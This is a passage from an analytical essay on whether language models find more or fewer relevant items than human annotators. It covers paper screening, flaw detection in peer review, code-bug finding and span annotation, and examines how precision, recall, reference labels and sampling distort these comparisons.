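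The pairs miss more than five times as many relevant papers as otto-SR, yet the accuracies differ by only 0.1 points. Rejecting all 10,000 papers would give an accuracy of 98.0%, higher than either. otto-SR finds 30 more relevant papers but also raises 20 more false alarms, so it is preferable unless a false alarm is at least one and a half times as bad as a miss. In a systematic review, a miss is normally worse than a false alarm.

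The human pairs' stricter standard for accepting papers can't explain most of the gap between their recall and otto-SR's. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones (*d*′) from reluctance to accept a paper (*c*). The pairs were more reluctant than otto-SR (*c* was 0.59 for them and 0.10 for otto-SR), but they were also worse at telling the papers apart (*d*′ was about 3.0 for them and 3.9 for otto-SR). If they lowered their threshold enough to match otto-SR's recall, they would wrongly accept about 1,240 papers in the example, compared with otto-SR's 206.

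That calculation treats each pair as one observer and assumes that the evidence follows bell curves with equal spread for relevant and irrelevant papers. A simpler argument requires only that people accept the most promising papers first, so that each further false alarm brings in fewer relevant papers than earlier ones did. The pairs found 163 relevant papers with 186 false alarms, or 0.88 per false alarm. Another 20 false alarms could then have brought in at most about 17 more, for a total of about 180, compared with the 193 that otto-SR found.

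The human figures may still understate what people can do because they average over five reviews. Averaging the results of people with different thresholds makes them look less able than they are, as Oakden-Rayner and Palmer showed for doctors. Some of the misses could also come from the rule for combining two opinions rather than from the individual readers. If readers' mistakes are independent, a recall of 81.7% means that each person finds about 90% of the relevant papers when both members of a pair must accept a paper, but only about 73% when a third, equally able person settles disagreements.

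The reference labels are another weak point, because the original reviewers missed papers too. In a later phase of the study, otto-SR repeated and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its careful reviews of medical evidence. It found 114 eligible studies, where the original reviewers had 64. Some of the additional studies may be newer than the original reviews, but probably not all. After two people checked the system's output, the new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and those of a third no longer significant. If the five reviews in the screening test had similar gaps, some of the papers counted as otto-SR's false alarms were relevant ones that the original reviewers had missed.

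Cao's 2026 conference abstract of the same title calls the performance "superhuman", and the project's website advertises better specificity than people as well as better recall. The published specificity was 0.2 points lower than people's. The results support the claim that otto-SR finds more relevant papers than pairs of graduate-level researchers at about the same false-alarm rate. Nobody compared it with the most experienced reviewers available, such as people who screen papers for a living.

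### Newer screening studies

GPT-5 screened papers about as well as a pair of people in a small study, *Using a large language model as a third reviewer* (Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues, 2026). The model and two people independently screened the same 251 papers on three topics in orthopaedic surgery. A senior researcher settled every case where the two people disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, and these decisions completed the reference labels. The counts below are totals across the three topics.

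| | Relevant papers accepted (of 39) | Irrelevant papers accepted (of 212) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37 | 1 |
| Both people, before discussing disagreements | 33 | 3 |
| The people, after a third person settled their disagreements | 38 | 3 |

Here people missed one fewer paper than GPT-5 and raised two more false alarms, the opposite of the pattern in the otto-SR study. With so few relevant papers, neither difference means much. GPT-5's recall of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 99%. The last row also favours the people, because the same person settled their disagreements and decided which answers were correct.

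The design has two further problems. Nobody checked the papers on which the people and GPT-5 agreed, so any mistake they shared counts as correct. GPT-5 had also screened the titles and abstracts earlier, so any relevant papers it rejected at that stage never entered the test. The study is more convincing evidence that GPT-5 is useful alongside people, because GPT-5 accepted the one relevant paper that both people had missed and rejected the three irrelevant ones that both had accepted.

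A study of abstract screening shows how reporting only the best figures can hide a trade-off. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 records from Cochrane reviews. When the best model score is compared with the best human score, the models seem better on all three measures: recall (100% against 77.5%), precision (92.7% against 91.1%) and balanced accuracy (90.4% against 86.5%).

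However, these maximums can come from different models and prompts. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, and the models' top score was 0.904, so the model with perfect recall had a specificity of at most 81%. The same calculation gives a specificity of at least 95.5% for the person with the best balanced accuracy. This model therefore wrongly accepted at least four times as large a share of the irrelevant records as that person did.

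Not every model has high recall. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) found that openly available models matched the 86.6% recall that earlier research had reported for people, but that people had higher specificity. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026), Meta's LLaMA 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant papers and LLaMA 4 Scout found 80%. Neither model had higher recall than the pairs in the otto-SR study, although the two studies used different papers. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026), three models screened titles and abstracts with recall between 77% and 100%.

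Strong models also differ in which error they tend to make. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026) recommends Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when missing papers would be the more serious error and GPT-5 when false alarms would be. Some models with suitable prompts therefore miss less than people do, but it is worth measuring a model's recall before relying on it.

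When relevant papers are very rare, even a good screener has low precision. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues, 2025) had three small models rate papers from three earlier reviews. A majority vote of the models accepted every paper included in the final reviews. Its specificity was between 86.5% and 96.1% at the strictest of three cutoffs. One of the reviews had 21,116 search results but included only 25 papers. Even a specificity of 96.1% would produce more than 800 false alarms in that review, for a precision of 3%.

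That figure looks less bad beside the original reviewers' precision, which was 8%. They had passed 322 papers on to the full-text stage to end up with the same 25. Their recall can't be calculated from these data, because the final list contains only papers that they had let through. It would be 100% however many they had missed. Sciurti and colleagues don't present the human decisions as a baseline, but readers can easily take them for one.

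### Flaws in research papers

No complete list of a paper's flaws exists, so *PRISM* (Loc, Viet and colleagues, 2026) pooled the flaws that any human or automated reviewer had raised. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite checked each one against the paper, discarded the invalid ones, merged duplicates and labelled the rest critical or minor. The human baseline comes from the official peer reviews of 600 papers at the machine-learning conferences ICML 2025, NeurIPS 2025 and ICLR 2026. Five automated reviewing systems reviewed the same papers.

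| | Critical flaws found | Minor flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 31.1% | 25.3% |
| Reviewer2 | 64.4% | 47.0% |
| DeepReview | 34.9% | 23.1% |
| TreeReview | 24.5% | 31.6% |
| CycleReviewer | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| SEA | 19.7% | 20.8% |

Reviewer2 found about twice as many critical flaws as people, but three of the five systems found fewer than people did. Reviewer2 and TreeReview both ran on Qwen models with about 14 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference between them. Reviewer2 writes questions about each aspect of the paper and then answers them, which probably makes its search more thorough. It may also have used a newer version of Qwen.

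A general-purpose model can reach high recall without specialised software. On a subset of 60 papers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 68.5% of critical flaws with a single prompt, while people found 37.0%.

Gemini rejected only about 3.6% of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised, compared with about 16.2% of CycleReviewer's, so Reviewer2 did not get its high recall by inventing flaws freely. Among the flaws that human reviewers raised, Gemini rejected 5.8% of those raised by only one reviewer and 3.6% of those raised by several. All these rates are probably too low, because Gemini tended to accept doubtful flaws, especially vague ones. In one case, Reviewer2 flagged a paper for not explaining how much computation its method needed, although the paper reported training times. Still, the rates give little reason to think that people were more careful than Reviewer2.

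The size of Reviewer2's lead depends heavily on which model checks the flaws. Loc and colleagues repeated the analysis on 150 papers with two other models as judges.

| Judge | Reviewer2 | Human reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 61.3% | 30.8% | 30.5 points |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 44.8% | 31.6% | 13.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.5% | 37.4% | 5.1 points |

Reviewer2 finds more critical flaws than people do under all three judges, but its lead could be large or quite small. The results also moved in people's favour when experienced researchers replaced Gemini as the judge on a sample of the flaws. The lead implied by the headline figures of 64.4% and 31.1% is therefore best read as the upper end of a range.

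Loc and colleagues compare Reviewer2 with individual reviewers, whereas a conference assigns several people to each paper. If three reviewers each found 31.1% of the critical flaws independently, together they would find 67%, slightly more than Reviewer2. Reviewers do seem to notice different things, since 83.6% of the valid flaws found by people came from only one reviewer each. The paper describes two submissions in detail. Three reviewers together found 11 valid flaws in one, four found 14 in the other, and Reviewer2 matched both totals. Two examples chosen as illustrations aren't enough to generalize from, but an editor with three or four human reviews may already have a list as long as Reviewer2's.

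Adding the model would still help, because its list contained different flaws. In the first submission, Reviewer2 and the people both identified only two of the same valid flaws. Reviewer2 flagged assumptions in the mathematics, such as treating often-correlated quantities as independent. People noticed that the authors claimed a benefit they had never measured. In the second, people asked for comparisons with established software, while Reviewer2 flagged uncertainty about whether the method would work on much larger problems.

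Some of the human reviews may also have involved AI. Loc and colleagues cite estimates that 17–21% of reviews at recent conferences did. If AI helped those reviewers find more flaws, unaided people would score lower than the baseline suggests.

### Bugs in code

In an older study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people missed more bugs than CriticGPT but also raised fewer false alarms. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out problems in code. The researchers had a known answer for each piece of code in the test.

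1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs, recording a description of each.
2. CriticGPT, ordinary ChatGPT and other contractors reviewed the altered code. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and took about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code and look things up in manuals.
3. Contractors who didn't know who had written each review judged whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it left out any serious problem, and whether it contained invented or trivial ones.

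Both models caught many more of the inserted bugs than people did. The choice of bugs, if anything, put models at a disadvantage, because the contractors who inserted them were asked to choose ones that a model missed at least once in three attempts. But people's reviews contained far fewer invented or trivial problems. The editor's choice between a thorough list and a reliable one applied here too. The study doesn't establish which was better for OpenAI's aim of improving its training data.

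McAleese and colleagues also used a second set of bugs, which contractors had noticed during their normal work. These bugs were more natural, but people had already found all of them, so the set favours people. Contractors still preferred the models' reviews of code with naturally occurring errors in 63% of cases.

Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments as a draft, which they could edit, delete or add to. Their reviews were more thorough than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own reviews. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, probably because contractors often deleted its comments but seldom added their own.

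OpenAI could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems, and longer lists contained more real bugs but also more false ones. Teams of people and CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any of these settings, reporting fewer false problems at the same level of thoroughness, so they weren't just being more cautious. People could evidently tell which of the model's comments were wrong, even though they would have missed many of the real bugs by themselves.

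CriticGPT's false-alarm rate is a poor guide to today's much stronger models. In *PRISM*, two years later, the system that was best at finding flaws did not have a clearly higher rate of invented flaws than people did. The tasks are too different for this comparison to measure progress, but we shouldn't assume that models still raise more false alarms than people.

### Why people miss things

Researchers often attribute human misses to fatigue. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* (2026), for instance, describes human screening as prone to fatigue and inconsistency. This explanation is plausible, since Cao and colleagues estimated that people need 530 hours to screen 7,000 articles, but none of the studies above tests it. A simple test would be to record the order in which people saw the papers and check whether they missed more towards the end of a session.

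Lack of time is another common explanation, particularly for peer reviewers with many papers to read. The CriticGPT study is some evidence against this, because contractors missed bugs despite spending a median of 50 minutes on fairly short pieces of code. But lack of time could still have played a part, since the study didn't vary the time and contractors may have wanted to move on. Giving some people twice as long for the same items would show how much time matters.

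McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why the contractors had missed so much. They mainly blame short reviews, then gaps in knowledge, such as of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. The short reviews suggest that people stop looking once they have found enough to criticise. This could also explain the small overlap between human reviewers in *PRISM*, because people who each stop after a few findings will often have found different ones. Differences in the reviewers' expertise could explain it too.

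Stopping early is a less likely explanation for misses in paper screening, because screeners have to decide about every paper. A more natural explanation is that relevant papers are rare, so someone who has rejected the last hundred may expect the next one to be irrelevant too and read it less carefully. The 800 Cochrane records are some evidence against rarity as the main cause, because the best person found only 77.5% of the relevant records even though the set was balanced. This assumes that people screened only those records and not the full search results. None of these studies tested the effect of rarity directly by giving people the same papers among different numbers of irrelevant ones.

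Another result from OpenAI suggests that people often miss problems they would recognise when pointed out. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, contractors who saw its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT's help, only 6% received a substantially lower rating. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. The comments may also have persuaded some contractors of problems that weren't real. Even so, it seems unlikely that contractors could have confirmed so many problems if lack of knowledge were the main obstacle.

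A more basic objection is that some of these omissions aren't failures. A peer reviewer is asked to advise the editor and help the authors, not to list every flaw in a paper, and two serious flaws may be enough to recommend rejection. If the reviewer notices a third serious flaw but leaves it out, *PRISM* counts it as a miss, while Reviewer2's procedure pushes it to cover every aspect. On this view, the study compares two different tasks.

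The objection is stronger for minor flaws, which a considerate reviewer might leave out on purpose, than for critical ones. The authors need to know about every critical flaw, and the editor may not find the first two convincing. But the line between critical and minor is uncertain, because Gemini and the experts agreed only modestly on it (a weighted kappa of 0.35).

Loc and colleagues' results don't show that people and Reviewer2, an automated system, differ in whether they adjust their effort to the decision to accept or reject a paper. Human reviews found 4.9 points fewer of the critical flaws in accepted papers than in rejected ones, as one would expect if reviewers who like a paper list fewer problems. Because none of the automated systems showed a statistically significant difference, Loc and colleagues conclude that these systems apply the same standard to all papers. But Reviewer2's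 difference was slightly larger than people's, at 5.8 points, and fell short of significance only because its scores varied more.

The objection applies less to the contractors in the CriticGPT study, who were paid specifically to review code, and hardly at all to paper screening, where every paper needs a yes or a no. The screening studies are therefore the best evidence that people really overlook things, and *PRISM* is the weakest. To make peer review comparable, researchers could ask some reviewers to list every flaw they can find, pay them for the extra time, and give the model the same instruction. If human recall then rose close to Reviewer2's, the gap would have come mostly from what people were asked to do.

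## Marking passages in text: who marks too much and who too little

In some annotation tasks, annotators mark the exact words that matter, such as a mistranslated phrase or a person's name. Researchers call each marked stretch a span. Spans are harder to score than yes-or-no answers because two annotators can notice the same problem but mark slightly different words. Comparisons of people and models on these tasks differ on who marks more, even when they test the same models.

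### When two marks count as the same

Suppose a summary reads "The hotel has a heated outdoor pool and free parking", but the pool is indoors. The reference marks "a heated outdoor pool", and an annotator marks only "outdoor pool".

If the boundaries have to match exactly, this small difference counts as both a false alarm and a miss, because the annotator's mark matches nothing in the reference and nothing matches the reference mark. Precision and recall are both 0. Someone who overlooked the error would have made only the miss. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), a study of language understanding in safety-critical settings, uses this strict rule and also requires the right category.

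The loosest rule counts any overlap as a match. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) criticizes both this rule and exact matching. Exact matching can reject a good mark because of one unimportant word, while under the loose rule anyone who marks the whole sentence gets a perfect score.

Other rules fall in between. *To Aggregate or Not to Aggregate. That is the Question* (2024), on descriptions of legal problems, also scores individual words. *Mycelium* (2026), on detecting made-up statements in model output, accepts any mark that lies entirely within a reference mark. The table gives precision, then recall.

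| The annotator marks | Exact match | Any overlap | Shared words | Within the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "outdoor pool" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.00, 0.50 | 1, 1 |
| "a heated outdoor pool and free parking" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.57, 1.00 | 0, 0 |
| The whole sentence | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.40, 1.00 | 0, 0 |

When researchers count shared words or characters, someone who marks long passages seems thorough and someone who marks short ones seems cautious, even if both noticed the same error. In one case from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), a person's mark was 60 characters long and another mark was 40. The 34 characters they shared made up 85% of the shorter mark but only 57% of the longer one.

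How software locates the marks can matter even more. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four models quote each translation error and give its position in the text. At least 80% of the positions pointed to words other than those quoted, so the researchers searched the text for the quoted words instead. If they had relied on the positions, the models would have seemed to miss most errors and to raise false alarms throughout the text.

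### Six models and 45 crowdworkers

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on three marking tasks. They collected new human marks for one task, which was to find errors in short weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from data. Annotators sorted the errors into six categories, such as "contradictory", "misleading" and "not checkable".

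1. Seven of the researchers marked the same 12 texts. Their average F1 with one another was 0.444.
2. On Prolific, 230 people took a qualification task. Their first language was English, and they had an approval rate above 99%. After a tutorial, they marked five of the 12 texts, and the 50 whose F1 against the researchers' marks was above 0.5 qualified.
3. Forty-five of these people marked 1,200 new texts. A second annotator marked 475 of the texts, but the models' scores use only the first annotator's marks as the reference.
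4. Six models received the same guidelines as the people, including advice to skip anything they were unsure about. The models also had to give a reason for each mark.

The pass mark was higher than the researchers' average agreement with one another, though the five test texts may have been easier than the rest.

Kasner and colleagues gave partial credit for overlapping characters. If *A* is the set of marks to be scored, *R* is the set of reference marks, and |*a* ∩ *r*| is the number of characters that a mark *a* shares with its match *r*, then

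precision = (1/|*A*|) Σ |*a* ∩ *r*| / |*a*| and recall = (1/|*R*|) Σ |*a* ∩ *r*| / |*r*|.

They calculated each score twice, once ignoring the category and once giving credit only if the category matched. Only the last column of the table takes the category into account.

| | Marks | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the right category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 3,214 | 0.365 | 0.388 | 0.377 | 0.181 |
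| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,387 | 0.532 | 0.310 | 0.392 | 0.233 |
| GPT-4o | 2,284 | 0.391 | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.206 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,865 | 0.442 | 0.457 | 0.449 | 0.299 |
| o3-mini | 1,836 | 0.542 | 0.395 | 0.457 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2,517 | 0.488 | 0.438 | 0.462 | 0.277 |
| People (the reference) | 2,981 | – | – | – | – |

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same F1, but Llama marked more than twice as many passages. It found something wrong in 93% of the texts, compared with 56% for DeepSeek and 71% for people. The DeepSeek-R1 in this test was a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training to reason before answering. That training probably explains the difference, since both models have 70 billion parameters.

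### When many of the human marks are wrong

These scores treat every human mark as correct. The researchers also reviewed 216 model marks from the error-finding task and a propaganda task, without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% correct. They then reviewed 108 of the crowdworkers' marks and judged 45.3% correct.

The crowdworkers did only the error-finding task, so a fair comparison leaves out the propaganda marks. In error-finding, 52 of 108 model marks were correct, compared with 49 of 108 human marks, a difference too small to be meaningful in samples of this size. But the models' total combines very different results from those that reason before answering (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Gemini) and the other three.

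| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong category | Incorrect | Undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (108 marks) | 49 | 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |
| Three reasoning models (54 marks) | 33 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Three other models (54 marks) | 19 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 0 |

The reasoning models almost never marked something that was fine, while people did so in 29% of cases and the other models in 44%. Reviewers saw the models' reasons, which may have made some doubtful marks more convincing, but the human marks came without reasons. The model sample also contained equal numbers from each category, so its percentages don't describe typical marks. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap between the reasoning models' two incorrect marks and the other models' 24, since both groups gave reasons and were sampled the same way.

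Errors in the human marks lower a good model's precision. The model marks that reviewers judged correct had only a 51% character overlap with human marks, so a model whose marks were all correct and overlapped to that extent would have a precision of only about 0.51. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored slightly above that, so nearly all of their marks could point to real problems even though their precision looks mediocre. Part of the shortfall comes from differences in where marks begin and end, and part comes from errors that people missed, because a model's correct marks on those errors are counted as false alarms.

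Wrong human marks lower a model's measured recall. If 29% of human marks are wrong, a model that marks every real error and nothing else can have a recall of at most about 71%. A model that repeats the crowdworkers' mistakes would score higher. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 look equally good by F1, but reviewers rejected eight of Llama's 18 marks and only one of DeepSeek's.

### The same models on other tasks and languages

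The other two tasks used existing human marks. Professional translators had marked errors in translations from English for WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, and experts had marked 18 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling, in 100 news articles.

| Number of marks | Errors in texts written from data | Translation errors | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,981 | 2,090 | 1,439 |
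| Llama 3.3 | 3,214 | 6,361 | 574 |
| GPT-4o | 2,284 | 4,866 | 246 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2,865 | 3,782 | 803 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,387 | 2,586 | 459 |
| o3-mini | 1,836 | 3,039 | 376 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2,517 | 2,181 | 1,864 |

All six models marked more translation errors than the translators did, and five of the six marked far less propaganda than the experts did. GPT-4o marked more than twice as many translation errors as the translators, but only about a sixth as many propaganda passages as the experts. Its propaganda marks averaged 91 characters, compared with 40 for the experts, so one of its marks could cover several of theirs, but it still marked well under half as much text in total. Models may have stopped listing passages too early in the propaganda articles, which averaged 914 words, compared with 26 for the translations.

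The difference between people and models also varied by language, mainly because people's marking varied. In the eight languages with separate figures, the models averaged between 1.1 and 1.9 marks per translation. People averaged from 0.2 in Japanese and Chinese to 2.5 in Icelandic, the only one of the eight in which they marked more than the models. This variation may partly reflect worse translations into Icelandic and partly how strict each group of translators was.

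Models marked more names than people did in some languages and fewer in others. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 the guidelines that volunteers had used to mark the names of people, places and organisations, and deliberately didn't adjust the prompts. On a set of sentences translated into many languages, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite generally marked 30–90% more names than people did. In English, for example, people marked 682 names and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. But in Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer names than people did.

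Blevins and colleagues report only the numbers of marks for this comparison, but these counts set upper limits on precision and recall. If each human mark can match only one model mark, GPT-5 Mini's precision in English was at most 54%, because it made 1,262 marks and people made 682. A model that marks 60% fewer names than people has a recall of at most 40%.

Blevins and colleagues suspect that the extra marks were often general references to organisations rather than names. They don't explain why there were too few marks in Hebrew and Korean. Korean attaches endings to names, which makes boundaries harder to place, but a misplaced boundary still produces a mark. The models therefore probably overlooked names, unless the software discarded marks it couldn't locate in the text. Blevins and colleagues chose the models to balance performance against cost and didn't tune the prompt, so the result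 is weak evidence of what the best available systems can do.

### Which people and which prompt

The translators' marks from WMT may be a poor reference. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) had three professional linguists independently mark errors in 600 English–Russian translations from the 2024 and 2025 contests. It used two linguists' marks as the reference and scored the third linguist like any other annotator.

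| Who marked the errors | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 44.3% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Russian speakers without translation training, comparing two translations | 47.1% | 39.3% | 42.8% |
| The same kind of annotator, one translation at a time | 46.4% | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| WMT annotators | 61.9% | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4, short published prompt | 43.0% | 24.6% | 31.3% |
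| GPT-5.4, prompt based on the WMT annotators' guidelines | 54.8% | 27.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4, best single prompt | 46.2% | 51.5% | 48.7% |
| Three models combined | 45.8% | 60.3% | 52.1% |

The WMT annotators had the highest precision but found only an eighth of what the linguists marked, which works out to roughly a fifth as many marks as a linguist made. Some of this gap comes from the instructions, because the linguists' guidelines also covered negligible or arguable errors. But the WMT annotators found only 27% of the serious errors, while the third linguist found 65%. Many of the models' apparent false alarms in Kasner and colleagues' translation task may therefore have been real errors, at least in Russian.

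The prompt based on WMT's guidelines allows the fairest comparison with the WMT annotators. GPT-5.4 found more than twice as many errors with this prompt as the annotators did, at somewhat lower precision. The best prompt, which included solved examples that several linguists had agreed on, raised the model's recall above the third linguist's. Popov and colleagues chose the best prompt using the same translations as for the final scores, so its figures are probably a little too high, but that can't explain why its recall was twice the short prompt's.

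Prompts can also reduce the number of marks. In a preliminary test by Kasner and colleagues, Llama 3.3 averaged 2.4 marks per text with the standard prompt and 3.4 when the detailed guidelines were removed from it. When they told the model to reason step by step, the average fell to 0.8, because it tended to produce arguments against marking an error and then leave it unmarked.

*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) found that all three models it tested were stricter than human annotators. An early version of its prompt asked for up to five errors per translation, which could encourage a model to look for more.

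AI suggestions also make people mark more. In an experiment that Almaghout and colleagues cite, the average rose from 0.5 to 1.6 marked errors per passage. They describe this as higher recall, but a count alone doesn't show whether the added marks were right.

### Extra marks that are wrong and extra marks that are right

Anyone can raise recall by marking more passages, so higher recall is impressive only if precision holds up. GPT-4o's precision did not hold up in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), a study in which two crowdworkers checked each of 496 short hotel summaries against the hotel's full description. On the hotels with shorter descriptions, one set of workers marked 144 passages, the other marked 161 and GPT-4o marked 298. The scores below use the first set's marks as the reference and ignore error categories.

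| | Marks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second set of workers | 161 | 0.288 | 0.280 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 298 | 0.198 | 0.425 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 3 | 93 | 0.226 | 0.175 | 0.197 |

GPT-4o had an F1 close to that of the second set of workers, but it made nearly twice as many marks, and a smaller share of them matched. o3-mini marked very little, but its marks were accurate. Telling the models to be more lenient and showing them a correct summary made them mark more errors.

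People over-marked in this study too. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and specialists who reviewed 60 human marks found that 32 were not errors. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long description marked it as unsupported. Because the human marks are so unreliable, GPT-4o's low precision against them is weak evidence that it marks poorly. The reasons it gave for its marks were frequently nonsensical, which is stronger evidence.

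In a study of emotions in social media posts, the models' higher recall did not come with lower precision. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of unreliable annotators by having 123 people label 729 of their own posts, choosing the emotions they had expressed from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people and five models then labelled each post as a whole, without marking passages. Three of the six shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

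| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three people different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models found more of the authors' emotions than similar people did, with the same precision. In signal detection theory, this would count as a real advantage, because being more willing to say yes normally lowers precision.

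The size of the advantage is uncertain because people ticked emotions on a list of 28, where it is easy to skip one, while the models had to answer yes or no for each emotion. The majority vote probably also hurt people's results more than the models', since people were unanimous on 70% of decisions and the models on 84%. Asking people for 28 separate answers would test whether the list format explains part of the advantage.

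Sampath and colleagues found that models often marked passages in neutral text as emotional, so the result does not show that models recognise emotion reliably in other settings.

### The labels that Duolingo's annotators missed

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of people marking too little. Annotators for the language-learning app Duolingo had labelled whole sentences with attributes of the likely speaker, such as "parent" or "vegetarian", so that the app's characters would say suitable things. Measured against later, more careful labels, their routine labels had precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female".

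The choice of sentences makes the recall look lower than it was. Gao and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label part of the collection, then selected about two sentences where it disagreed with the original label for every one where it agreed. Suppose the annotators had correctly labelled 900 of 1,000 sentences spoken by parents. A sample with all 100 misses but only 50 of the 900 correctly labelled sentences would show a recall of 33% instead of 90%.

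The guidelines had also changed. GPT-4o summarised patterns in sample sentences, and language experts used its summaries to write more detailed rules. The label "adult", for example, came to include professional, financial and civic responsibilities. Someone who had followed the old rules could therefore be counted as missing a label that those rules didn't call for. Other corrections are debatable. In one case, a human was counted as missing the label "vegetarian" on the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which a meat-eater might say on a friend's behalf.

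Claude mostly affected which sentences people looked at again. The models had less influence on the final labels, because one annotator per language relabelled the sentences without seeing any model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed some of the disagreements with the model and made the final decisions.

A more serious problem is that the published figures are inconsistent. With precision above 0.9 and recall above 0.8, Cohen's kappa between the old and new labels would be above 0.8. The paper's appendix gives 0.23 for "male" and 0.17 for "female", and the one attribute with lower precision can explain at most one of these. The study is reasonable evidence that annotators working through batches of more than 10,000 sentences overlook things, but not that they overlook half of them.

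### Patterns that recur

Routine annotators marked little but mostly correctly in the WMT data and, less certainly, at Duolingo. The pairs of people who screened papers in the otto-SR study also missed more than the model did. By contrast, in both studies where crowdworkers checked texts against a source, a large share of their marks were on text with nothing wrong. One possible reason is that annotators who overlook a mistranslation leave it unmarked, whereas those who overlook a supporting fact in the source see a correct statement as an error.

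Models as a group don't consistently mark too much or too little. GPT-4o marked too much in translations and hotel summaries but too little in propaganda. GPT-5.4 found a quarter of the linguists' marks with one prompt and half with another. A result for one model with one prompt therefore can't establish that models in general over-mark, even on the same task.

Agreement on minor errors is again low, both between people and between models and people. On translations from the 2023 WMT contest, Almaghout and colleagues found that the F1 between two people was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. Between a model and a person, it was 0.31–0.43 for major errors and 0.12–0.17 for minor ones. Whether an annotator seems to mark too much or too little therefore depends partly on how many minor errors the reference includes, so researchers should report precision and recall separately for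 major and minor errors.

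## Whether a gap between people and a model is real

A model that scores five points above people on a test may have no real advantage, because both scores would change if the researchers repeated the study. The human score depends on which items and people they chose. A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

### How much the choice of items matters

If someone gets a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen items right, the usual 95% confidence interval is

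*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Over many studies, about 95% of 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value. Suppose 20 of 100 sentences contain an error, and a proofreader finds 12 of those 20 and raises 12 false alarms.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80 of 100 = 80% | 8 points |
| Recall | 12 of 20 = 60% | 21 points |
| Precision | 12 of 24 = 50% | 20 points |

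Recall depends only on the 20 sentences with an error, and precision only on the 24 flagged ones. Measuring this recall to within 8 points would take about 144 sentences with an error, or 720 sentences in total.

Researchers can save work by adding extra sentences with errors, but then they have to reweight the results. Suppose they use 200 sentences with an error and 200 without. With the same skill, the proofreader finds 120 errors and raises 30 false alarms, so precision rises from 50% to 80%. To correct for this, researchers weight each sentence by its type's share of ordinary text divided by its share of the sample. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for sentences with an error and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the others. The weighted counts are 48 correct flags and 48 false alarms, which gives the original precision of 50%. Accuracy and F1 need the same weights, but recall and specificity don't. The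 extra errors should also be a random selection of all errors. If researchers use a model to find them, the sample will lack the errors that model misses, and the model's recall will look too high.

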